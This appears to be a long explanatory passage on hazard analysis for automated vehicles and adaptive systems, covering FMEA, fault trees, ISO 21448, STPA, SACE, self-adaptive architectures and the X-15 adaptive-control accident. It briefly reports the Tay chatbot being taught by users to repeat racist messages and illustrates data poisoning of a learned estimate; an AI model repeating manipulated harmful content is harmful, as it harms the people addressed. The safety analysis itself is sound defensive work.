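*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from a list of components and the ways each can fail. For each failure, engineers work out how it affects the rest of the system, how serious that effect is, and whether anything would detect or prevent it. They record the failures in a table, usually ranked, with countermeasures. One row for the emergency brake might record that the radar can lose power, that the car would then not brake for an obstacle, and that a warning light would alert the driver.

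A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its possible causes. Suppose the brake ignores a stationary car only if the radar and the camera both fail, or if the actuator that applies the brakes fails. If each sensor has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the actuator one in ten million, the chance of the event in that hour is about

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

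Engineers use the tree to find which combinations of failures are enough to cause the event and, if they know the failure rates, to calculate how likely it is. They can multiply the two sensors' failure probabilities only if the sensors fail independently. Wet snow across the front of the car could blind both at once, but an engineer who lists only broken parts would leave it out because both sensors are intact.

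ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults in electrical and electronic systems, has a hazard analysis that comes before either of these. Engineers take a function of the vehicle, ask how it could malfunction, and combine each malfunction with driving situations. They rate each combination by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs, and how well the people involved could control it. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special level. The output is a list of safety goals, each with its level. If unintended full braking in motorway traffic gets the top rating on all three scales, the goal of preventing it gets level D, or level C if any one rating is a step lower.

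ISO (2022) explains the limit of this approach in its introduction to ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262. The ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe, and covers faults that make the system depart from it. If the designers knew that their software would occasionally confuse a sign with a vehicle, a braking system that does so has not departed from its intended function. ISO concedes that one could call such a weakness a systematic fault, but treats it separately because it needs different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives sensor noise as an example, and finds it unclear how engineers would validate a safety concept in the presence of noise using only the measures in ISO 26262.

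### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 deals with *functional insufficiencies*, which are either gaps in a specification, like the Airbus rule at Warsaw, or limits in technical capability, such as a sensor's short range. A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a scenario that activates an insufficiency. In ISO's road sign example, the insufficiency is the brake's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance on that stretch of highway leads to the mistake. The braking happens only when both are present, so engineers have to look for pairs of insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

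The search also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a town may create a triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep can no longer correct the system's errors, though sleeping does not cause them. In another of ISO's examples, harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive, one condition leads the car onto a wrong path, and another stops the driver-monitoring camera from detecting the inattention. Engineers who examined the steering and the camera separately could easily judge each weakness tolerable.

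*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of work under the standard. Engineers first list the hazardous behaviours that the specification could produce. They set a behaviour aside if every hazard it leads to is generally controllable or harmless. Unintended braking stays on the list because drivers behind cannot always avoid a collision. They then search systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they modify or restrict the function and start again. The hazard analysis explicitly extends beyond the operational design domain.

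ISO 21448 recommends searching in two directions, according to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on finding triggering conditions. Engineers can start with an unsafe behaviour and look for weaknesses that would explain it, or start with a condition such as low sun and work out its consequences.

The standard also divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether anyone knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

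| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The brake handles a stationary car in daylight, and the engineers have confirmed it | The brake reacts to a certain kind of sign. Engineers assess the risk and change the function if necessary |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the brake would cope | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the brake would misbehave. Engineers try to discover such cases, and argue from statistical tests that the remaining risk is low enough |

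Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One unknown scenario that every commuter meets in November could matter more than a thousand that each occur once in a decade.

For the emergency brake, an annex to the standard shows how to set the acceptable rate of false braking, which may be no higher than the rate of rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If drivers in a country cover M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is B = M/A. With round figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is two million kilometres. As with the target of one hazardous event per ten million hours, developers need about three times the average, or six million kilometres,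 without false braking to be 95 per cent confident that the brake meets the limit.

Betschinske and colleagues consider the comparison cautious in one respect, because not every false braking ends in a collision. But it ignores that an emergency brake cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so it may overstate the brake's benefit. They then assessed proposals for reducing test driving. Several had potential, but all had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. For higher levels of automation, the same calculation gives test distances too long to drive in practice.

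### Rare conditions and resilience to them

Burton and McDermid object that ISO 21448 limits how likely unknown triggering conditions are, but does not address how the system should cope when one occurs. Developers who follow the standard find as many triggering conditions as they can, deal with them through design or restrictions, and argue that the rest are sufficiently improbable. Burton and McDermid argue that some will remain, especially those that depend on a particular combination of surroundings and internal states. It is easy to predict that low sun will affect a camera, but such combinations may be impossible to predict. The claim that the remaining conditions are rare is also uncertain, and becomes more so as the system grows more complex, so Burton and McDermid call for resilience as well as robustness.

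They made this argument in January 2023, seven months after the current edition appeared. In July 2026 ISO still had only a working draft of the second edition, so the 2022 text is still the right one for testing the argument.

Burton and McDermid overstate one supporting claim, that the standard gives no guidance on setting quantitative criteria for whether few enough unknown conditions remain. The annex on the emergency brake gives a worked example of a quantitative criterion for the risk from one hazardous behaviour, and the standard lists several principles for choosing one, such as requiring a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Their complaint is fairer for more automated vehicles. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds the standard vague on how to break down a limit for the whole vehicle into performance that engineers can verify in each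 component. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but finds no set limits on the number or probability of remaining hazardous scenarios.

The text also contains two elements of resilience, one of which is its definition of *fallback*. This includes a response by the driver or the system after detecting an insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour. A car that detects a disagreement between its radar and camera could pull over without identifying the cause, which would be resilience to an unknown condition. But the definition does not oblige a developer to build a response for every unknown condition, and the car has to detect that something is wrong. When the emergency braking software misclassifies a sign as a vehicle, it brakes for the supposed obstacle without detecting any problem.

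The other element is field monitoring, which ISO added in the 2022 edition. Before release, developers must define a process for collecting evidence during operation, and they may have to reconsider the risk if they discover a previously unidentified hazard or triggering condition. This could protect the rest of the fleet after the first incident, but not the people in the car involved.

The objective for unknown scenarios, as Reichenbächer and colleagues quote it, is to show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a system's ability to recover well can help to meet this objective. However, a developer could also meet it with a system that copes badly with every unknown condition, provided such conditions are rare enough. Burton and McDermid's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form.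 Resilience helps a developer to satisfy the standard, but the objectives that Reichenbächer and colleagues and Betschinske and colleagues describe do not specifically require resilience to unknown triggering conditions.

### STPA on an emergency brake

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, starts from how a system is controlled rather than how its parts fail. A controller can cause an accident by giving a command that is wrong in the circumstances, even if no part has broken. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent failures to unanticipated interactions among components that met their requirements, sometimes triggered by a component fault. Their examples include the crash of Air France flight 447, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the British Post Office's Horizon scandal. An annex to ISO 21448 illustrates STPA as one way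 to look for triggering conditions.

The analysis begins with the *losses* that the engineers want to prevent. For the emergency brake, these are injuries to people and damage to the car or its surroundings. Next come the *hazards* that could lead to them:

- H1: The car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time.
- H2: The car slows so abruptly that the vehicle behind cannot stop.

The engineers then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. The driver operates the pedals. The emergency brake's computer sends commands to the brake actuator, and the sensors return speed and distance. Each controller, human or computer, acts on its own model of the situation, and these models can conflict in ways that a parts list would not show. For example, the driver may believe that the brake will respond to a parked car, while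 the computer has classified that car as part of the roadside.

The engineers then ask when each command in the diagram would be unsafe. There are four kinds of *unsafe control action*.

| Kind | Example for the braking command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking for a stationary car while the driver is looking away | H1 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Full braking for a road sign with a lorry close behind | H2 |
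| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts 20 metres from a stationary car when the car needs 25 metres to stop | H1 |
| Too long or stopped too soon | Braking stops because the radar loses the obstacle for a moment | H1 |

In the third row, the car is travelling at 72 kilometres per hour and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Because it starts braking five metres too late, it hits the obstacle at about 32 kilometres per hour. Late braking might appear in an FMEA as an effect of a slow processor, but engineers using STPA have to consider it even if every processor is fast enough.

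The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur and how a correct command could fail to have its effect. Suppose the computer assumes a dry road, but the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. The car then needs 100 metres to stop. If it starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 62 kilometres per hour, even though the sensors, software and brakes all work as designed. In another scenario, the computer commands braking in time, but the driver overrides it by pressing the accelerator in alarm.

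The scenarios lead to requirements, such as estimating the road's grip before calculating when to brake. They also show conflicts between requirements. Waiting half a second for a second sensor to confirm an obstacle would prevent some false braking, but at 72 kilometres per hour the car travels another ten metres in that time. An engineer who considered only false braking might choose the delay without noticing the extra distance.

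The control structure can include people and organisations as well as machines. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards in the system's social setting.

### Looking inside the learned component

STPA leads an engineer to ask why the computer classifies the road as clear. If a learned model produced that classification, the cause may be how developers trained it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and all 31 treated the learned component as a single unit.

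Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds to the control structure in two places. First, engineers draw the component's development as control loops, in which the developers are controllers and their design choices are control actions. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this on an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The unsafe control actions included a wrong setting for the training procedure and an incomplete reward function. If the developers penalise collisions but forget a secondary goal, the trained brake may give wrong commands on the road.

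Second, engineers trace how the layers of the neural network process data. Plain STPA identified that the learned component might not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA identified possible causes within the layers. For example, an early layer might examine the image in steps that are too coarse and lose information that later layers need.

Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with plain STPA by rating each on six attributes. They judged that STPA identified hazards and their causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA took more time and was more difficult. They were rating their own method, and did not have separate teams analyse the same brake or count the hazards that each method found or missed. They call the result unsurprising, because a larger diagram contains more control actions to examine. The difference between the methods is smaller than the ratings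 suggest, since two of the surveyed papers had already included development in their models.

The requirements DeepSTPA produced are a weaker point. They include training on more varied data and balancing exploration of new actions against use of those already known to work, which most developers of such systems would do anyway. As worded, the requirements give no threshold, so a tester could not show that a brake had violated them. Locating a hazard in the training procedure is useful, but someone still has to write a checkable requirement to address it.

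For plain STPA, Qi and colleagues relied on an earlier study by Sun, Li and Zio, which compared it with FMEA and two other methods on an emergency brake and also supplied the attributes for their ratings. Such ratings can describe how methods differ, but someone choosing between STPA and FMEA would want to know how many real hazards comparable teams found with each, how many they missed, and how long they took. We would need the same information to judge language models as analysts. The survey includes a 2023 study that used ChatGPT to help with an STPA of an autonomous vehicle. A language model can list many unsafe control actions in seconds, so a long list is not evidence of a good analysis.

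### Decisions, deviations and leaving the domain

SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, starts instead from the decisions the system makes. Hawkins and colleagues have engineers first break each operating scenario into steps. Some steps are decision points, and others are points of understanding, which engineers phrase as yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is an obstacle in the path. At each decision point, the engineers list what could be true in the world, what the system could represent as true, and which options it has.

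One example is a car about to enter a roundabout, where it may meet a cyclist. The car can enter or wait, which gives eight combinations.

| Cyclist present | Car believes a cyclist is present | Car enters | Car waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Possible collision with the cyclist | Safe |
| Yes | No | Possible collision with the cyclist | Safe, though for no good reason |
| No | Yes | Safe | Unexpected stop, possible rear-end collision |
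| No | No | Safe | Unexpected stop, possible rear-end collision |

The table separates mistakes in perception from mistakes in decision-making. In the first row, the car has detected the cyclist and may still enter, so a better camera would not help. However, engineers leave the car's belief out when they write down the hazardous scenario, because "The car enters the roundabout with a cyclist to its right" is hazardous whatever the car believed. The false belief is only one possible cause. They then consider what would make the outcome worse, such as ice on the road.

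A later stage of SACE looks for failures that arise from the design. Hawkins and colleagues reserve FMEA and fault trees for detailed designs whose components are known. For earlier designs they suggest a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers apply guidewords to each element to prompt ideas about how it could deviate. For a perception component, "more" could mean reporting two objects where there is one, and "part of" could mean detecting a pedestrian's legs but not the rest. They also propose new guidewords for autonomy. "Intermittent" would have fitted the classifier at Tempe, which kept switching between classes. "Erroneous but credible" refers to wrong information that looks right, as when a sign appears to be a vehicle.

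The SACE stage on operation outside the intended conditions covers several ways a system could end up there. Conditions may change suddenly, as when a flash flood covers the road, or the boundary may be unclear. For example, an agricultural robot that can work in rain but not in snow has to decide what to do in sleet. Engineers describe the relevant features of the world outside the boundary and look for hazards there with HAZOP, STPA or FRAM, a method that examines how ordinary variations in linked activities combine. They would find, for instance, that landing at once is no longer a safe response for a drone that the wind has carried out to sea.

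Recognising the boundary can be difficult because the system cannot always measure it directly. One car in the guidance has a limit on rainfall and judges rainfall by the speed of its automatic wipers. This is acceptable because the wipers switch to their rapid setting before the rain reaches the limit. Engineers consider what happens when the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case, the system could recognise the boundary too early, too late, wrongly or not at all, or could hold its conclusion for too long or too short a time.

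Hawkins and colleagues do not expect the description of the outside world to be complete, because engineers can analyse only the aspects of it they can imagine.

### What the model leaves out

That admission applies to all the methods. Burton and McDermid write that the ability to predict failures caused by interactions is "inherently restricted by the model chosen" to represent the system and its surroundings. An FMEA covers only the components on its list, and an STPA covers only the controllers and commands in its diagram. Engineers who leave the training team out of the diagram will not find an incomplete reward function, however carefully they apply the four kinds of unsafe control action.

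Even with a well-chosen model, engineers can miss a hazard by asking the wrong question. Suppose Uber's engineers had applied the SACE scheme with the question "Is there an object ahead?" The software at Tempe had detected an object more than five seconds before impact, so belief and reality would have matched in the table. The table would have shown a mismatch only if the question had been whether the object was about to enter the car's lane. An engineer who thought of that question would already have been close to finding the hazard.

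Using several methods helps, provided their models differ. An engineer who draws an STPA diagram may notice a dangerous delay that an FMEA table has no column for, and an FMEA may reveal a connector that the diagram omits. But the same team brings the same assumptions to both, which is one reason Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking the list of hazardous scenarios through independent review or simulation. Test driving depends less on a model of causes. A car that brakes for no reason on a real road reveals a problem even if nobody had imagined its cause, though rare problems may not show up in any feasible test.

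The limits of a model also matter more for some tasks than for others. Burton and McDermid propose that developers and regulators assess how hard it is to model everything relevant to a task before allowing its automation. A function that reads traffic signs and warns about the speed limit leaves less uncertainty than one that recognises pedestrians in a city. They expect such assessments to be relative to systems that engineers already understand well, because no absolute scale exists. They also think that STPA and FRAM could be extended to cover uncertainty in specifications and assurance arguments, as well as the influence of management and regulators on technical failures.

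### New hazard analysis for AI

Bloomfield and Rushby put new methods of hazard analysis first on their list of urgent research topics, but they think existing methods still have some use for AI. When a system has a specific function, engineers can predict many hazards from that function and its surroundings, and can anticipate others by asking how a careless or malicious person would behave in the same role. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter to learn from casual conversation, was repeating racist messages within a day because users had taught it to. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this.

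General-purpose systems are harder to analyze because the analyst would have to consider every function people might use them for and every place they might be deployed. A system that can converse also becomes involved in its users' work and relationships in ways its designers did not plan. This makes the system's boundary unclear, and an engineer who draws it too narrowly will leave out the interactions that cause harm. An emergency brake has only a few commands and one driver, but analysts could disagree even about who the controllers are for an assistant that answers questions from patients, doctors and administrators.

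Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise how developers analyse such systems now. Developers often concentrate on the model's reliability and neglect harm from malicious use, or name an enormous risk without tracing how it would come about. Some then rely on red teams, groups who try to provoke bad behaviour, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider suitable for initial exploration but far too weak as assurance against a catastrophe. They want methods that cover the whole life of a system, from building a general model to its effects on customers and the public, and that include harms that build up slowly. One suggestion is to extend the guidewords in methods such as HAZOP, as the SACE guidance does for perception.

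## Analysing a system that adapts or learns in operation

An FMEA table or an STPA diagram describes a system as it was when the engineers analysed it. That is enough for an emergency brake whose software changes only when the manufacturer replaces it. The delivery van changes more often. It slows down in heavy rain, adjusts its braking to the grip of the road, and revises its estimate of how people behave at each crossing, so by March it may behave differently from when the assessor examined it in January.

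### Four kinds of change

For each change, an assessor needs to know who makes it and whether anyone can check the result before the system uses it.

| Change | Who makes it | When someone can check it | Example in the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | The developer | Before release | New camera software |
| Mode switch | The system, choosing among modes that engineers designed | Before release, for each mode and each switch between modes | Half speed in heavy rain |
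| Parameter tuning | The system, adjusting a number in a fixed formula | Before release for the permitted range, though not for every sequence of values | The braking rate the van assumes, adjusted to the measured grip |
| Learning in operation | The system, using data it meets | Before release for the learning procedure, but for its result only after the data arrive | The estimate of how often people step out at a crossing |

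Engineers can list modes and test them. A van with 12 modes has 12 × 11 = 132 possible switches from one mode to another, which are tedious but feasible to test. Aircraft have long used a version of this called *gain scheduling*. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller responds to an error, such as a nose that points too high. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains that engineers store a set of gains for each combination of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the flight computer selects the right set. At any one flight condition the controller is an ordinary one with fixed gains, so engineers can test it in simulation and in flight. In 2008 this was the only kind of adaptive flight control that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved for commercial airspace. Its weakness is that engineers have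 to list the conditions, and they cannot list every way a wing can be damaged.

There is no sharp boundary between tuning and learning. A van that adjusts its assumed braking rate after every stop is learning one number from data. The practical difference is how much engineers can examine in advance. They can test a single number from 1 to 8 in small steps, but they cannot do the same for a neural network with a million weights.

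Keeping a system fixed also has hazards. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of faults in computer-controlled machines, gives the example of a drone that takes on a payload. The load changes how the drone responds to its motors, and if the firmware keeps the old control gains, the drone becomes unstable, even though no part has broken and the code may contain no bug. Testing often misses such faults because the laboratory did not reproduce the combination of conditions that exposes them.

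### One system that changes another

Engineers often divide an adaptive system into two parts. The *managed system* does the vehicle's work, such as steering and braking. The *managing system* monitors the managed system, analyses the results, plans a change and executes it. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the vehicle, its surroundings and its goals. This arrangement is called MAPE-K, after the initials of the four steps and "knowledge".

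Suppose the van drives onto an icy road. The monitor collects wheel speeds, the analysis detects that grip has dropped, the planner picks a lower speed and a longer braking distance, and the executor writes both into the brake controller. Each of these steps can introduce a hazard that the van would not have without adaptation.

The diagnosis may be wrong. A failing wheel sensor can produce the same readings as ice, and a van that mistakes the fault for ice and slows sharply on a dry main road may be hit from behind.

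A correct change may also come too late. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second squared, the van starts braking 14.5 metres before a crossing. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. If the four steps take three seconds, the van covers 30 metres with the old settings. If it comes to a crossing in that time, it will still start braking 14.5 metres away and will reach the crossing at 8.4 metres per second.

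A system may pass through an unsafe configuration while switching between two safe ones. Suppose the van's sensors have a range of 30 metres. In its wet mode, the van drives at up to 8 metres per second and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, so it can stop in 16 metres. In its dry mode, it drives at up to 15 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it can stop in about 28 metres. Both modes are safe. But if the executor raises the speed limit first and the program crashes before it changes the braking, the van may drive at 15 metres per second with gentle braking and need 56 metres to stop. Changing the braking first would avoid this, but someone has to notice that the order matters.

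Finally, two controllers may interfere with each other. A pilot who finds an aircraft sluggish pushes the stick further. If an adaptive controller raises its gain at the same moment for the same reason, the two corrections add up and the aircraft overshoots. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control In-flight Evaluations*, NASA used a piloted aircraft to investigate adverse interactions between the adaptive controller of its Space Launch System rocket and a proposed manual steering mode.

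Burton and McDermid still think that this architecture could make systems more resilient, including to unforeseen triggering conditions. But they see a difficulty with the managing system's model of risk, which has to cover dangers that the managed system misses. At Tempe, a managing system could have slowed the car when the classification kept changing, but only if an engineer had already recognised those changes as a sign of danger. That engineer could equally have corrected the prediction software. The semantic gap therefore affects the managing system as much as the system it manages.

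Burton and McDermid also list three tasks that adaptation adds to assurance. Engineers have to keep producing evidence that the system meets its requirements, find a way to avoid revalidating the whole system after each change, and choose what to observe to detect when the assurance process itself has failed.

Established resilience frameworks give limited help with such systems. In the widely cited frameworks and standards reviewed in *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (Vogel and Langendörfer, 2025), technical measures such as redundancy and firewalls do not adjust themselves, and organisational measures change only after an incident or at a periodic review. Vogel and Langendörfer propose adding a layer that switches countermeasures on and off in near real time, and a slower layer that learns from the results. To an assessor, the fast layer is another managing system.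 Because it can deactivate a safeguard, a wrong diagnosis in that layer could remove protection when the system needs it.

### STPA with the managing system in the diagram

Most hazard analyses of adaptive systems have considered causes only in the managed system and have assumed that the managing system works correctly. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to cover both. It keeps STPA's four steps and adds one after the control structure is drawn, in which engineers classify each adaptation by its effect on safety and by when they can show it to be safe. The class determines the minimum that the analysts must consider.

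| Type | The adaptation | What analysts must at least consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect any safety function | A measuring or adjusting device that interferes with one, for example by taking up a controller's processor time |
| I | Picks from a fixed set of options, each safe in all conditions | An option from outside the set, an option wrongly applied, or a corrupted list of options |
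| II | Picks from a fixed set of options, each safe only under stated conditions | An option applied when its conditions do not hold, monitoring data that are late, missing or wrong, or an outdated record of the current configuration |
| III | Uses options that engineers could not list or show to be safe beforehand | Everything under Type II, plus a fail-safe configuration that comes late or not at all, and goals that are outdated or in conflict |

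The van's rain mode is Type II, because driving at normal speed is safe only if the road really is dry. Its learned estimate for a crossing is Type III if the van uses it to choose a speed.

Diemert and Weber also supply a reference diagram as a starting point for analysts. It begins with a box each for the managed and managing systems. The analysts first add the managed system's controllers and physical processes, and any outside disturbances. Next they add *probes*, which take measurements for the managing system, and *effectors*, which carry out its changes. They then split the managing system into its four steps and the store of knowledge. Last, they add anyone or anything that can change the goals of the adaptation, such as a human operator. Four controllers in this diagram share one model, whereas in ordinary STPA each controller has its own model of the process it controls. A single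 wrong entry in the shared model can therefore cause errors in all four.

Diemert and Weber tried the method on a toy water heater of their own and on two systems that other researchers had published.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| DeltaIoT, a wireless network of security sensors | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
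| UNDERSEA, an unmanned underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario for the sensor network, interference stops some sensors from transmitting. The managing system detects this and generates options, but no option satisfies all of its conflicting goals, so the planner produces no plan. The network stays as it was, and the security staff never hear of an incident. Every step before the planner worked, and an analysis confined to the sensors and radios would have revealed the interference but not why the network failed to recover.

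Checking during operation can be no better than the model it relies on. The underwater vehicle checks each new configuration mathematically before using it, based on stored knowledge of how speed affects the accuracy of the sensors. In one scenario that knowledge is wrong. A sensor slows down, the managing system chooses a speed that is too high for it, and the vehicle records inaccurate data.

These results show that engineers can apply the method and that it produces believable scenarios, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether it finds more than ordinary STPA or whether different analysts would reach similar results. The counts also depend on choices about detail, since they wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action, out of many more possible combinations. The method also assumes a MAPE-K design, in which an engineer can identify the part that does the adapting.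 When a neural network revises its own weights, it may be impossible to separate the planning from the analysis.

### When data change the model

Under the obligations for Type III, an analyst asks whether the stored knowledge is wrong. If the system learns, the analyst also has to ask how that knowledge could become wrong. A simple learner is enough to show the main ways this can happen.

Suppose that for each crossing the van keeps an estimate *p* of the chance that a person at the kerb will step out. After every encounter it calculates

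new *p* = 0.9 × old *p* + 0.1 × *x*

where *x* is 1 if the person stepped out and 0 if not. Near a school, *p* has settled at 0.30 during term.

*Forgetting* is the loss of earlier knowledge as new data replace it. In the summer holidays the van meets thirty people at this crossing, none of whom steps out, and its estimate falls to 0.30 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.013. On the first morning of the new term, the van treats the crossing as one of the safest in town. If the engineers reduce the weight of each observation from 0.1 to 0.01, the estimate falls only to 0.22, but it also responds slowly to a real change. After thirty encounters it has moved about a quarter of the way to the new value, compared with 96 per cent with the original weight. The problem is worse in neural networks, because the same weights serve many situations and training on one can degrade performance on another.

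A *feedback loop* arises when a system influences the data it learns from. Suppose a van estimates how likely pedestrians are to step out at each crossing. A high estimate makes the van crawl towards the crossing. People see it crawling and step out in front of it, so the estimate rises further. If the van's route planner avoids crossings with high estimates, the van stops collecting data there, and the estimates stay high even if a crossing becomes safer.

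This kind of loop is well studied in flight control. As Jacklin explains, a learning controller improves by observing how the aircraft responds to its commands. Once it controls the aircraft well, the commands and errors become tiny and the data contain little except measurement noise. The algorithm may then fit its model to the noise, and the learning can diverge. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances to keep the data informative, though this makes the flight less steady, or they can switch learning off while the error is small. Jacklin notes that such fixes are easy to try in simulation but difficult to verify by analysis.

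*Drift* is a gradual change in the conditions that a model describes. Bulusu gives mechanical wear, draining batteries and changing road friction as examples. Drift is a reason to let a system learn, but learning does not reveal what has drifted. If the van's camera slowly gets dirtier, it detects fewer people stepping out. The learner receives the same data as it would if the crossing had become quieter, so it wrongly lowers its estimate, whereas a fixed model would have kept the old one.

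In *poisoning*, an attacker supplies the data the system learns from. Someone who waves the van through the school crossing ten times lowers its estimate from 0.30 to about 0.10 without touching its software. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racist messages from its users in a similar way. Filters that reject implausible data help little, because each of the ten encounters is ordinary. Bulusu describes the same difficulty with attacks on sensors, where attackers have shaped false signals to look statistically like expected noise.

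Engineers can limit all four. They could stop the van from using an estimate below a set minimum near a school, or make it test each revised estimate against a stored set of past encounters. Both measures require engineers to recognise a correct answer, which may not be possible with a neural network. Jacklin's example is a single artificial neuron with six weighted inputs. If some inputs depend on each other, as two accelerometers on the same wing may, several different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, or the algorithm may never settle on one set. An assessor then has no correct set of weights to compare with the learned ones.

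### Adaptive flight control since the X-15

Aviation has the longest history of using adaptive systems in safety-critical roles, and that history includes a fatal accident. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. The pilot could select the control gains on two of the three aircraft. On the third, the X-15-3, an adaptive system called the MH-96 set them automatically. It was designed to keep the gains as high as possible without causing sustained oscillation.

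On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what happened after a B-52 bomber released the aircraft.

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Electrical arcing from the motor of an experiment begins to disturb the aircraft's electrical system, and continues for nearly three minutes |
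| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports that the computer and instrument malfunction lights are on |
| 2 min 54 s | The flight controller assures him that he is looking "real good" |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to direct control of the small steering rockets with the left stick. He apparently forgets to disengage the MH-96 |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
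| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues trace the start of the X-15 accident to the experiment on board, not to adaptation. Nobody had tested the experiment for the high-altitude environment because managers did not consider it critical to the flight. They also think that the pilot, Adams, could very likely have recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) points to interactions between the electrical, control and instrument failures, and to oversights in how the designers presented information to the pilot.

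Yet the oscillations destroyed the aircraft after it had left the spin. Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gains were near their maximum. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging the system would probably have prevented the oscillations. One contributing factor they list is a design that let a failure in the adaptive system interfere with the pilot's control.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that the accident was still the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The number is low partly because few such vehicles have carried people.

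Control theory has advanced since then. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's behaviour with a detailed model of the MH-96 and designed a replacement controller whose stability they could prove. Such proofs usually rely on a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity *V* that behaves like the energy of a ball in a bowl. It is positive whenever the system is away from its target state, and it never increases:

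*V*(*x*) > 0 and d*V*/d*t* ≤ 0

Jacklin accepts the mathematics of the stability proof but doubts that it is enough for certification. The proof applies to a model of the aircraft, and damage can make that model wrong just when a pilot would most want the controller to adapt. The proof also does not show how quickly the controller learns. A controller that takes two minutes to recover from a damaged wing may be provably stable but too slow to be useful in flight. For the X-15, a stability proof would have addressed the oscillations but not the arcing or the misleading display.

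### The gaps that Jacklin listed

Jacklin divided DO-178B, the guidelines that the FAA then used for aircraft software, into 25 topics. He judged that 19 of them, including coding standards, configuration management and problem reports, were no harder for adaptive software. The six he judged harder were performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, the certification plan and the records of the software's life cycle.

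Most of these problems arise because there is no agreed measure of good adaptation. For a conventional controller, engineers state a *gain margin*, which is how far the gain can rise before the aircraft becomes unstable. An adaptive controller changes its own gain, so the margin has no fixed value. Jacklin wanted evidence that the learning reaches the right values stably and quickly enough, but found no accepted procedure for producing it.

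He expected simulation to provide much of the evidence, but the number of cases grows quickly. Testing every combination of ten uncertain quantities, with five values for each, takes 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, runs. NASA was developing search programs that steer the simulation towards regions where stability is getting worse. These programs might find the dangerous cases in fewer runs, but they cannot guarantee to find them all.

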